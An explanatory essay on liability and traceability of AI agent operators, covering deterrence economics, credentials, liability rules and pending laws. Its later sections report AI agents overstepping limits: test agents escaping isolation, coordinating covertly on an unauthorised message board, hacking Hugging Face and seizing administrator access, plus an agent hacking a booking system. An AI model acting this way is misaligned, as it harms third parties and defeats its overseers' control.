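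The seal gives the dissident almost no protection, because the ministry and the Center belong to the same state and no technical barrier stops an authority that can compel both. Each can log its own half of a trace, but no oversight body can currently combine the logs to see who was identified. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* acknowledges these limits. Under its own test, such a system is inadvisable where courts don't credibly constrain the tracing authority, though the paper declines to judge whether China's courts do.

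Cryptography could make the seal stronger by dividing the power to trace among five bodies and requiring at least three of them to take part in any trace. The Chinese designers accept that this would resist abuse better than their own system, but expect the state would still appoint the bodies. The European Union's digital identity wallet instead lets users decide what to reveal. That protects the dissident, but the hotel cannot trace an operator who reveals nothing.

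Defenders of tracing point out that people can rarely make remote payments or contracts anonymously. This is a good argument for sealed names on agents that pay, sign or cancel things, but not on agents that read, publish or write to journalists. A rule could require sealed names only for the first group, but harassment and some kinds of fraud would then be harder to trace. Registration in China's system is voluntary under present law, but it becomes harder to avoid as more services require a credential.

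Sealing the name also burdens victims, who can't look up the owner themselves and have to persuade an authority to start a trace. The hotel may well do that over a €12,000 loss, but a guest who loses €90 probably won't. An operator whose agent causes hundreds of such small losses may therefore never hear from any of the victims.

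## When the risk of being traced makes operators take care

An operator that never hears from the people its agent harms has little financial reason to protect them. A credential could give it a reason by making those people more likely to claim compensation. Whether the operator then takes more care depends on what that care costs and how much it would reduce payments to victims.

Suppose a travel company runs an agent that makes and cancels group bookings. Each year there is a 10% chance that the agent cancels a batch of bookings by mistake, which would cost the hotels $100,000. The company could cut that chance to 2% by paying someone $5,000 a year to approve bulk cancellations.

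Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economics of accident law, measures such a risk by its total cost to everyone:

*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*,

where *x* is spending on care, *p*(*x*) is the chance of harm at that level of care and *h* is the size of the harm. Without the approver, the total is 10% of $100,000, or $10,000 a year. With the approver, it is $5,000 plus 2% of $100,000, or $7,000. Under strict liability, a company that always paid for the harm would face exactly these sums and would hire the approver.

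Companies don't always pay. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, distinguish two reasons. A disappearing defendant never has to answer in court, perhaps because the victim can't find it, can't prove that it caused the harm, misses a legal deadline or decides that suing costs too much. A judgment-proof defendant loses in court but can't pay the full amount. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan put both problems into one formula. In this notation, the company chooses *x* to minimise

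*x* + *p*(*x*) · *a* · min(*h*, *y*),

where *a* is the chance of sanction, *y* is the company's reachable assets, and min(*h*, *y*) is whichever of the harm and the assets is smaller. For an agent's operator, *a* is the chance that someone traces the action to it, times the chance that a court then holds it liable, times the chance that the judgment can be enforced. A credential can raise the chance of tracing, and therefore *a*, but it adds nothing to *y*.

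### When a credential changes the decision

The approver reduces the chance of harm by eight percentage points, so hiring one saves the company money only if 0.08 × *a* × min(*h*, *y*) is more than $5,000. This means the expected sanction, *a* × min(*h*, *y*), must exceed $62,500. The expected sanction is the average amount the company would pay each time the harm occurred.

In the first four rows of the table, the combined probability of liability and enforcement is 0.8. In the last row, the company is certain to face a sanction.

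| Chance of tracing | Chance of sanction | Reachable assets | Expected sanction | Yearly cost without approver | Yearly cost with approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | $100,000 or more | $16,000 | $1,600 | $5,320 |
| 0.7 | 0.56 | $100,000 or more | $56,000 | $5,600 | $6,120 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | $100,000 or more | $72,000 | $7,200 | $6,440 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | $30,000 | $21,600 | $2,160 | $5,432 |
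| 1.0 | 1.0 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $3,000 | $5,600 |

Tracing has to work about 78% of the time before the approver is worth the money. A credential that raises the chance of tracing from 0.2 to 0.9 therefore leads the company to hire the approver, while one that raises it only to 0.7 makes the company worse off but no more careful. The hotel's six-step trace in the earlier example works 74% of the time, just below the threshold. Liability and enforcement matter as much as tracing. If their combined chance were 0.6 instead of 0.8, even perfect tracing would bring the expected sanction to only $60,000.

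If the company has $30,000 in assets, no credential would lead it to hire the approver, because the most it can lose is less than half the $62,500 loss that would justify the hire. A credential could still lead it to buy a cheaper measure. If that measure worked as well as the approver, the company would pay up to $1,728 for it at a 0.9 chance of being traced, compared with $384 at 0.2.

A company may also be able to adjust care gradually, for example by choosing how many hours to spend testing the agent. It then keeps spending until another dollar of care saves only a dollar in expected payments. Suppose each dollar lowers the chance of harm by the same proportion, from 10% with no care to 2% at $5,000. A company that always paid for harm in full would spend about $3,630 a year on care. With a 0.9 chance of being traced, it would spend about $2,610. With a 0.7 chance, it would spend about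 $1,830, leaving a 5.5% chance of harm. With a 0.2 chance, it would spend nothing. A moderately good credential is therefore more useful when care can be increased gradually than when the only option is a single $5,000 job.

Most accident law uses negligence rather than strict liability. Under negligence, a careful company pays only for the approver, while a careless one still faces a claim in 10% of years, so the approver is worth hiring once the expected sanction exceeds $50,000. But a careless company may be able to argue that an accident would have happened even with an approver. If courts accept this whenever it is true, carelessness raises the company's yearly chance of liability by only eight percentage points, and the threshold returns to $62,500. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan prove the general version of this result for disappearing defendants. Victims also have to prove carelessness,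 mostly from the company's own records, which may also lower the chance of liability.

### A discount and a cap

Being hard to trace and having little money can reduce an operator's expected sanction by the same amount for one accident and by very different amounts for another. For example, if the sanction for an accident is $100,000, a rich operator with a 30% chance of being sanctioned expects to pay $30,000, and so does an operator that is certain to be sanctioned but has only $30,000. If the sanction is $1 million, the rich operator expects to pay $300,000, while the other still expects to pay $30,000.

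| Harm | Expected payment, 30% chance of sanction | Expected payment, $30,000 in assets |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $6,000 | $20,000 |
| $100,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| $500,000 | $150,000 | $30,000 |

The hard-to-trace operator discounts every harm by the same proportion. The poor operator has full reason to prevent small harms, but once a loss passes $30,000, further harm makes no financial difference to the operator. Better tracing gives the hard-to-trace operator more reason to prevent harms of every size, but doesn't change the poor operator's incentives.

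The cap especially weakens the incentive to take precautions that make accidents smaller instead of rarer. Suppose the travel company's agent will fail in 10% of years regardless of precautions, but a limit on bulk cancellations, costing $5,000 a year, would reduce the damage from $100,000 to $20,000. A company with $60,000 could pay for the smaller loss in full. Yet even if every failure leads to a claim, the company expects to pay $6,000 a year without the limit and $7,000 with it, so it doesn't adopt the limit. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that an operator in this position buys either the full precaution or none.

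### What a suit costs

A victim who knows whom to sue may still not sue. In one of Shavell's examples, $1 of care would reduce the chance of a $100 loss from certainty to 1%, but suing costs the victim $200. Victims therefore don't sue, and injurers have no reason to spend the dollar. For small harms like this one, a credential could help by making a claim cheaper to bring. For instance, a hotel could get the operator's name from the issuer without hiring an investigator.

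Claims also cost money. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar a victim receives. In the travel example, the approver saves $3,000 a year after wages, so suits are worthwhile as a deterrent only if they cost less than that per year on average. With an accident in 2% of years, each suit could cost up to $150,000 in total. The cost of issuing and checking credentials must also come out of the $3,000. If the operator is too poor for the threat of a suit to change its behavior, suits may still compensate victims but don't prevent accidents.

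Better tracing can also lead an operator to switch an agent off. Suppose the agent saves the travel company $4,000 a year. At a 0.2 chance of tracing, the company expects to pay victims $1,600 a year, so it keeps the agent. At 0.9, the cheapest way to run it costs $6,440, so the company stops. That is the right outcome because the agent costs society at least $7,000 a year in care and harm. Shavell points out that a negligence rule is less effective here, because a company that takes the required care pays nothing for the accidents that remain and so has too little reason to ask whether the agent is worth running.

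### Higher damages for operators who are hard to trace

Courts could make up for poor tracing by ordering a company to pay more than the harm it caused. If the company pays only with probability *a*, damages of *h*/*a* bring its expected payment back to *h*. At a 0.2 chance of tracing, the travel company would owe $100,000/0.16, or $625,000, each time a hotel won. Even without any credential, it would then hire the approver. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan describe punitive damages, which are added to compensation, as the typical remedy for disappearing defendants, and cite Gary Becker's 1968 article on crime and punishment.

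The remedy works only if the company has enough money to pay. At this chance of sanction, the travel company needs more than $390,625 in reachable assets before the approver is worth hiring. A company with $200,000 could pay for the harm twice over, but its expected sanction would be only 16% of $200,000, or $32,000. A good credential would do more than any award of damages to make this company take care. If the chance of tracing rose to 0.9, ordinary damages of $100,000 would be enough to make the approver worth hiring.

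The court also has to know *a*, which differs between operators. If it ordered every careless operator to pay $625,000, a company with a good credential would expect to pay $450,000 for a $100,000 harm, so it would do better to drop the credential and become harder to find. The court could avoid this by ordering operators who had made themselves easy to trace to pay about $139,000, and those who had not to pay $625,000. A company that could afford either sum would then expect to pay about $100,000 per accident with or without a credential, so it would have no reason to avoid one or to get one. A company with $200,000 would still do better without one, since it would expect to pay only $32,000.

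### Driving licences and hit-and-run accidents

All these calculations assume that operators know roughly how likely they are to be sanctioned and respond in proportion. Nobody seems to have measured whether operators of AI agents do. There is evidence about people in other settings, including drivers who become disappearing defendants by fleeing accidents.

In January 2015 California began issuing driving licences to unauthorised immigrants, and over 600,000 people got one in the first year. Lueders, Hainmueller and Lawrence (2017) studied the effect on accidents in *Providing Driver's Licenses to Unauthorized Immigrants in California Improves Traffic Safety*. They used monthly highway patrol records from 2006 to 2015 (Duan, 2017, *Should States Give Driver's Licenses to Unauthorized Residents?*) to compare counties where many people got the new licences with counties where few did. The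 state doesn't publish county figures for these licences, so the researchers estimated them from how far the total number of licences rose above its earlier trend.

Immigration Policy Lab's *Authorized to Drive*, a summary from the researchers' own institute, reports that hit-and-run accidents fell by 7% to 10%, or about 4,000 in the year, relative to counties with few new licences. The total number of accidents didn't noticeably change. Denning's *Study Suggests that Licensing Unauthorized Immigrants Improves Traffic Safety* gives the researchers' estimate that $17 million in costs moved from victims to the drivers at fault and their insurers.

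According to the researchers, drivers stayed because being identified had become less dangerous. An unlicensed driver who waited for the police had risked deportation and losing the car, which could easily cost more than $1,000 to get back. The new law forbade anyone from using the licence as a reason to investigate or detain its holder over immigration status. The result therefore doesn't prove that people behave better once the state has their name on file.

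Operators of agents may reason the same way. A small trader who is behind on taxes, or a migrant who runs an agent without a work permit, might be willing to pay for an accident their agent caused but fear what else an official could do with their name. They have a reason to avoid credentials, or to abandon an agent once it causes trouble. A rule that issuers may release a name only for claims about the agent's actions would remove some of that fear, much as the California law did.

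Later studies make the size of the effect less certain. Churchill, Mackay and Tan (2020), in *Driver's Licenses for Unauthorized Immigrants and Auto Insurance*, extended the California data to 2017 and found that the licences were associated with about 4.4% more collisions, though not more deaths. They also describe a 2018 study by the Institute for Social Research that compared counties by their share of unauthorised immigrants and found no link between the licences and hit-and-runs. One speculative explanation in that study is that the 2016 presidential election had revived the fear of deportation.

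*How Does Granting Driving Privileges to Undocumented Migrants Affect Traffic Fatalities?* (Amuedo-Dorantes and Dziadula, 2023) examines fatal accidents from 1990 to 2019 in six states with many unauthorised immigrants. After a state extended licences to them, the share of fatal accidents in which a driver fled fell by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points, from an average of 6%. But compared with Arizona and Texas, which never extended licences, the fall was only 0.1 points. Almost the whole effect came from comparing the other four states with one another as they adopted the policy at different times. Amuedo-Dorantes and Dziadula argue that Arizona and Texas are too different politically to be a good comparison. They may be right, but the result then rests on only four states.

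None of these studies found that drivers became more careful once they were more likely to stay and pay. This is weaker evidence against the deterrence model than it looks, because Shavell suggests that liability may add little to the care of drivers who already fear being hurt themselves. The travel company's staff don't get hurt when its agent cancels the wrong bookings, so the threat of a claim could add more to their care. Churchill and colleagues also found signs that more immigrants were driving alone to work, which could explain some of the extra collisions.

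The studies disagree on whether licences make drivers more able to pay for harm they cause. Lueders and Mumper, in *Driving while unauthorized*, found no change in car insurance in California, whereas Churchill and colleagues found about 1% more liability cover across the states with such laws. Even that increase came in a country where nearly every state requires drivers to buy insurance, and an agent credential includes no such requirement unless someone adds one.

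### Real names on South Korean websites

South Korea tried something closer to an agent credential. From July 2007, people had to verify their identity before posting on the country's largest websites. Most sites still let them post under a pseudonym, but the authorities could find their real name. The rule covered 37 sites at first and 153 from 2009. Anyone guilty of online libel faced up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 20 million won, about $20,000.

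In *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, Cho and Kim (2012) counted posts containing any of 34 swear words on two political forums, one that used pseudonyms and one that had always displayed real names. On the pseudonym forum, the share of posts with swear words fell from 5.16% in the 60 days before the rule to 3.71% in the 60 days after. On the real-name forum, it barely changed, from 4.66% to 4.71%. Over the same months of 2006, the pseudonym forum's share had risen from 5.95% to 6.68%. One would expect these results if the rule mattered only where people had previously felt hidden.

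The result is less clear for individual users. In the totals, the improvement was greatest among heavy users. But when Cho and Kim followed people who had sworn before the rule, light users swore less and heavy users became more likely to swear again. Part of the fall in the totals may therefore reflect a change in who was posting. Cho and Kim also note that most large Korean sites already checked identities at sign-up, so for many users the rule can't have made tracing much easier, though it may have reminded them that tracing was possible. Operators will also respond to how likely they think tracing is, so until people have seen a credential system lead to a successful claim, it may deter less than its technical quality would justify.

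Other studies found weaker effects or none. Woo, Nah and Choi (2010) compared posts and replies on a large community site before and after the rule. Slander and swearing declined in replies but not in the original posts, and people wrote less overall. *Identifying the Problem* (2009), an article in the *Journal of Korean Law*, called the system "relatively ineffective" at reducing libel. Poynter (2012) relays a report that a study by the country's communications regulator found that malicious comments fell by only 0.9%.

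By the 2012 general election, the government had announced the end of the rule, and some news sites had stopped checking identities while others continued. Cho and Kwon (2015), in *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming*, examined political comments on 26 sites during the campaign. Insults were more common on sites that checked identities. Commenters who chose to link a social media profile were less abusive, especially those who commented moderately often. But the sites chose whether to keep the checks, and those with the worst commenters may have had the most reason to keep them. Commenters who linked a profile may also have been politer to begin with.

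Online insults are hard to deter through tracing because victims rarely go to court over them. Suppose only one traceable insult in a thousand leads to a punishment. Raising the chance of tracing from 20% to 90% then raises the chance of punishment from 0.02% to 0.09%, which few people would notice. Many of the harms agents cause will be similarly minor, such as an unwanted message or a wrongly cancelled dinner reservation. A credential is more likely to change behaviour when each loss is large enough for somebody to pursue, or when one body can bring a single claim for all the small losses.

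The rule also discouraged lawful speech. In August 2012 the Constitutional Court unanimously struck it down, finding that it kept people from voicing dissent for fear of punishment, as Lee (2012) reported in *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*. A separate version for election periods survived until January 2021, when the same court struck it down in its *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns* (2021). In the terms of the model, people who fear a sanction for lawful speech will also take "care", which here means keeping quiet.

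### Certainty and severity

In the formula, a 16% chance of paying $625,000 has the same effect as the certainty of paying $100,000. Research on crime suggests that people don't treat the two alike. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed this research in 2013 and concluded that the evidence for deterrence is far more consistent for the certainty of punishment, mainly the chance of being caught, than for its severity. For example, extra police in high-crime places tend to reduce crime, while lengthening already long prison sentences seems to deter little additional crime.

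If operators are similar to criminal offenders, better tracing should do more good than higher damages with the same expected cost. In the model, this is also because raising a penalty beyond what someone can pay has no further effect. But being traced is only analogous to being caught by the police, and an operator who knows that courts rarely enforce judgments for damages may not mind being traced.

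Most of Nagin's evidence concerns individuals, many of them young and some acting on impulse, and companies may well behave differently. A bank that plans to run ten thousand agents will probably ask its lawyers about a small chance of a very large judgment, and its insurer may ask too. A student who leaves an agent running overnight is unlikely to consult a lawyer or be questioned by an insurer. A near-certain bill for $2,000 would probably deter the student more than a 2% chance of owing $100,000.

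## Which party the law holds liable

A victim who finds an agent's operator can recover losses only if a legal rule makes the operator pay. Suppose the hotel in the earlier example lost €12,000 and has traced the cancellation of its forty rooms to a travel company, which rents the agent from a large developer. Whether the hotel can recover the money from either company depends on what it has to prove against each.

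### Four rules for one cancellation

| Rule | What the hotel must prove | Most useful credential |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A company took too little care, and this caused the loss | That of whichever company was careless |
| Strict liability for operators | The travel company's agent caused the loss | The operator's |
| Product liability | The agent was defective when the developer supplied it, and the defect caused the loss | The developer's, with the software version |
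| Employer-style liability | The agent did something wrongful while doing the travel company's work | The operator's, with the agent's permissions |

To win a negligence claim against the travel company, the hotel has to show that the company failed to do something a careful company would have done, such as having a person approve bulk cancellations, and the hotel has little settled practice to point to. Many victims will still have to prove negligence. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo thinks courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current American law, at least if they see AI as socially useful.

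Anat Lior, another law professor, points out in the same article that a court doesn't always need to look inside the system. If a self-driving car runs a red light, the court may infer fault from that alone. The hotel's case is less clear, because even a careful company's agent might send a false cancellation after a stranger's email hijacks it. Even with better evidence, the hotel might not recover its loss, because the loss is purely financial, and courts in England, Germany and most American states usually refuse to compensate such losses in negligence when the two sides have no contract.

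Under strict liability, the travel company would be liable whether or not it had taken reasonable care. The signed message and a credential naming the company would be nearly all the evidence a claimant needed, so an operator's credential is most useful under this rule. The company could still argue that a thief had used its key to run some other program. It couldn't avoid liability by showing that a stranger had hijacked its agent, unless the rule made an exception for hijacking.

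Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product, even to people who never bought it. American courts often also require the victim to show that a safer design was feasible. The hotel can usually find out who developed the agent, but it will have more difficulty establishing which version ran that day and what the travel company had changed, and the developer will blame those changes. A developer's credential helps much more if it includes the version.

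An employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. This rule is hard to apply to AI agents because it requires the employee to have done something wrongful, and an agent has no legal duties to breach. A court or legislature could address this by asking whether the act would have been wrongful if a human employee had done it.

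It would also have to decide what counts as the agent's work. Axios describes an Australian case in which a user told an agent to find a place in a full fitness class. The agent allegedly broke into the booking software and removed another customer to make room. The user had not asked for the hacking. But employers often have to pay when an employee does an authorised job in a forbidden way, so the user might well be liable under a similar rule.

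A credential can identify the operator and also show what its agent is authorized to do. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that agency law can bind a company through "apparent authority" when the company's words or conduct lead others to reasonably believe that someone may act for it. If the travel company had given its agent a credential stating that the agent may cancel bookings, and the hotel had relied on that credential, the company could hardly deny that the agent had the authority.

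### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that liability should generally fall on whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply. With AI agents, that party is sometimes the developer and sometimes the operator.

Suppose 1,000 travel companies rent the same agent. As in the earlier example, each faces a 10% chance per year of a $100,000 accident and could cut it to 2% by paying an approver $5,000. The developer could instead spend $200,000 a year on a check that asks for confirmation before any bulk cancellation, which would cut the chance to 4% for every company. Without precautions, the expected harm is $10 million a year. An approver at every company would reduce the combined cost of precautions and expected harm to $7 million, while the developer's check alone would reduce it to $4.2 million. Adding approvers to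 the check would raise the total to $6 million, even if they prevented four-fifths of the remaining accidents.

If the law held only the operators liable, the developer might still build the check, because its customers would pay for it. A travel company that always paid for its accidents would save $3,000 a year by replacing its approver with the check, which costs the developer $200 per customer. But this assumes that travel companies know how often the agent fails and can take their business elsewhere. A small firm that rents an agent on standard terms probably can't judge how often it fails or negotiate with the developer.

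Suppose the developer has built the check, but one travel company switches it off to save its staff a few clicks. That company should be liable, because it could have prevented the accident with almost no effort by leaving the check on. To tell the two situations apart, a court needs both companies' names and a record of who changed the setting.

### Laws and proposals in early December 2026

| Measure | Status | Whom it mainly affects |
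|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Law; applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 | Developers |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Proposal, withdrawn in 2025 | Developers and operators |
| California's AB 316 | Law since 1 January 2026 | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI |
| AI LEAD Act (US) | Proposal | Developers, with operators as a back-up |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (US) | Proposal | Developers and operators of agents that hack |
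| AI AGENT Act (US) | Proposal, before a Senate committee | Providers of consumer agents |

The EU's new directive counts software, including AI, as a product. A developer is liable for harm caused by a defect even if nobody proves that the developer was careless. An operator that only uses an agent is not liable under the directive, but one that substantially modifies the agent can count as its manufacturer. Free open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt.

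The directive also helps victims get evidence. Once a victim has made a plausible case, the court can order the developer to disclose the evidence it has, and if the developer doesn't, the court presumes the product was defective. But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data, excluding business property and business data. If an agent erased a householder's family photos, the householder might have a claim. The hotel would have none, because it is a company and its loss is purely financial.

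Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In a country that misses the deadline, a victim generally can't rely on the directive itself against a company and has to use the older national rules.

The withdrawn proposal would have been more useful to the hotel. It covered fault-based claims, including claims by companies and claims against operators. In some cases, it would have let a court presume that a proven breach of duty had caused what the AI did. The European Commission made the proposal in 2022 and announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against careless operators therefore still depend on each country's law.

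California's AB 316 removes a defence without creating new liability. Baker McKenzie explains that a defendant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but may still dispute causation, foreseeability and its share of the fault. The travel company couldn't blame the agent, but it could argue that nobody would have foreseen the hijacking or that the developer was mostly at fault.

Existing American law may not make clear who is liable when an agent hacks into somebody's systems, as Johnson reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026). Several bills in Congress would clarify liability in these cases.

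The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed in 2025, would create federal product liability for AI. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product, and strictly liable for defects that made the product unreasonably dangerous. A "deployer", anyone who uses or operates the AI, would be liable in the same way only if it intentionally misused the AI or deliberately made a substantial change that the developer had neither authorised nor reasonably expected. A travel company that carelessly gave its agent too much access would not be liable on these grounds.

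The deployer's name would matter mainly when the developer is insolvent, beyond the court's jurisdiction or otherwise out of reach. The deployer would then be liable in the developer's place and could later try to recover the money. If the developer is in court and can pay, the judge would have to dismiss any deployer that had not modified or misused the product. It is unclear whether the hotel could sue under the bill, which includes companies among possible claimants but lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals in its clause on who may sue. State law might still help, since the bill would override it only where the two conflict and would let states keep stronger protections, as Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes.

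The AI Agent Accountability Act deals only with hacking. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced it on 1 October 2026, in a release that Targeted News Service carried. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, as 葉 reports in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (2026). Operators would face criminal and civil liability if they knew their agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. Developers would face both if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that the agent was able to hack.

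The test for developers is close to negligence. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley had described a test of "reckless design" two days earlier. Recklessness would be harder to prove than negligence. At a Senate hearing in between, the law professor Paul Ohm warned that prosecutors might struggle to apply hacking laws to agents, because those laws can require proof of intent and Congress wrote them for human offenders. Ohm recommended strict liability for developers. Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) describes a House proposal, the CLAIM Act, that would make it easier for third parties such as the hotel to sue developers.

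Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act is the closest of these bills to a credential scheme. It would let consumers use agents on large online platforms, but the companies providing them would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). His office's summary of the draft bill, *AI AGENT Act*, describes a registry of "trusted, secure AI agents". According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the FTC could remove providers that break the rules. A provider with a certificate from a recognised body would be presumed to comply, though others could rebut this.

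The register would identify the provider, though, rather than the person who gave the agent its task. The bill also does not settle who bears the loss when a properly authenticated agent does something its user never authorised. Davis Wright Tremaine give the example of a user who asks for a good hotel in New York and gets a much more expensive booking than expected. The user could look up the agent's provider, but other law would determine who pays the difference.

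### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that a swarm of AI agents had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment. METR, which evaluates AI systems, later investigated. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, METR found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them carried out the attack.

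Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the agents used stolen login details and a previously unknown security flaw. The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI said it learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face, as Stanciuc reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents had been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents had accessed five customer datasets.

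California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta alleges that they broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and by misleading the public about their safety practices. He also alleges that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a community shares.

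The complaint contends that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. It alleges that during testing the company deliberately left out or removed protections that it includes in its public models, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored signs that agents had escaped (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a passage that dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and blames OpenAI's decision to test such models without proper oversight.

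Bonta says OpenAI told his investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, while it had publicly disclosed only 27. Stanciuc lists some of the incidents that the complaint describes, including cases at the software repository RubyGems and at the Wikimedia Foundation. Agents also took data from Australian government websites. In another case, agents gained administrator access to important OpenAI systems, including the one that stores its passwords and keys. An agent with such access might be able to sign messages as a different agent.

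California wants the court to stop the practices and make the defendants return improperly obtained money and give up any profits from the practices. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 incidents, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them, a very small sum for OpenAI. If it counted a million misled users, they would owe $5 billion. The suit doesn't seek damages for Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own claim.

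OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit seems to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general's office. The state's claims are still allegations. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so the case had barely begun in early December.

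OpenAI was an unusually convenient defendant because it both built and ran the agents, has the money to pay, and is headquartered in the same city as the court. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, argues that California knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI. That is true, but filing a complaint doesn't establish liability, and identifying OpenAI didn't give California the evidence it wanted.

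The attorney general's office served a subpoena on 30 September. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Now that it has sued, California can ask the court to compel disclosure. A small victim like the hotel has no subpoena power before it sues, and may not be able to afford a long fight over documents afterwards. A credential on every one of the 700 agents would have confirmed whose they were, but not what OpenAI's staff knew in the weeks before the attack.

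Neither of California's claims requires the state to prove what a particular victim lost, so they also avoid the hardest parts of an ordinary accident case. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that a June 2026 Florida suit over ChatGPT accuses OpenAI of negligence and includes a strict liability claim, so that suit may test the ordinary rules sooner.

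Of the proposed federal laws, the AI Agent Accountability Act would have fitted the Hugging Face attack much better than the AI LEAD Act. Under the AI Agent Accountability Act, California could easily have shown that OpenAI knew its agents could hack, because OpenAI was testing their ability to do so. The dispute would have been about whether its safeguards were reasonable. The AI LEAD Act fits badly because its test for a defect applies at the time of "sale or distribution", and these were experimental models in OpenAI's own tests.

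### Should developers pay for operators' mistakes?

OpenAI was both the developer and the operator. Usually these are separate parties, and the operator may have misused the agent or set it up badly. The developer may still have contributed to the harm, since AISI found that some models attempted attacks far more often than others in the same simulated exercises. If a developer can make a model that stays within bounds even when the operator is careless, holding the developer liable gives it a reason to do so.

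A developer also learns about failures from thousands of customers and can fix a confusing setting for all of them. If a tenth of travel companies accidentally leave bulk cancellations unrestricted, the setting is probably badly designed. The AI LEAD Act follows this reasoning to some extent, since its strict liability covers products misused in a reasonably foreseeable way. Lior thinks the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, and that those who host or deploy the models should bear a share if their choices contributed to the harm. A large developer can usually pay damages, while a small operator may not be able to.

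Developers can reply that operators decide what an agent can access. Whoever sets up a hacking exercise, for instance, can check its internet connection far more easily than a developer can train a model that never exploits an open one. Customers would also have less reason to be careful if the developer had to pay for every accident. In the earlier example, the travel company that switched off the confirmation check would save a few clicks, while the developer would pay for the resulting losses.

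The developer would pass that cost on to its customers. Suppose half of them leave the check on and cause $4,000 of expected harm a year each, and the other half switch it off and cause $10,000 each. If the developer charges everyone the same, each customer pays $7,000 a year to cover the harm, and $3,000 of what each careful customer pays subsidises the careless ones. The developer could charge careless customers more, but it would have to monitor how customers use their agents, and a law firm or a clinic might reasonably object. It could also refuse to serve small firms. The developer of an open model can do none of this once others run the model on their own machines.

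An early court case suggests that a user's permission doesn't necessarily protect the developer. According to Baker McKenzie, a large online marketplace sued the developer of a browsing agent that used customers' accounts and disguised itself as a human visitor. A district court found that the marketplace would probably succeed under federal and California computer-access laws and ordered the developer to stop the agent. The court was not persuaded that an agent automatically has its user's permission to enter a site. The order is on hold during an appeal.

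The arguments for developer liability are strongest when many operators make the same mistake and weakest when one operator deliberately removes a safeguard. Most cases will fall in between, and a court will have to divide the blame. The AI LEAD Act would make developer and deployer "jointly and severally liable", which normally lets a victim collect full damages from either. But the act limits each party's liability to the harm its own conduct caused, so the hotel might still have to prove how much harm each one caused.

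It would be simpler for the hotel to claim the full €12,000 from the travel company, which could then recover the developer's share. The hotel would need only the operator's name and the signed message. The travel company is better placed to argue with the developer, because the two have a contract and the travel company knows which version it was running and which settings it had changed. The AI LEAD Act does roughly the opposite by making the developer the main defendant and the operator its substitute. It would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit the developer's liability, so the developer couldn't easily shift the cost back to the travel company. Making the operator pay first is easier for victims, but only if the operator has enough money to cover the claim.

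## Operators who cannot pay

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analyzed how people behave when they could cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, because either would take everything they have. As a result, they take too little care, take up risky activities too readily and have little reason to buy liability insurance.

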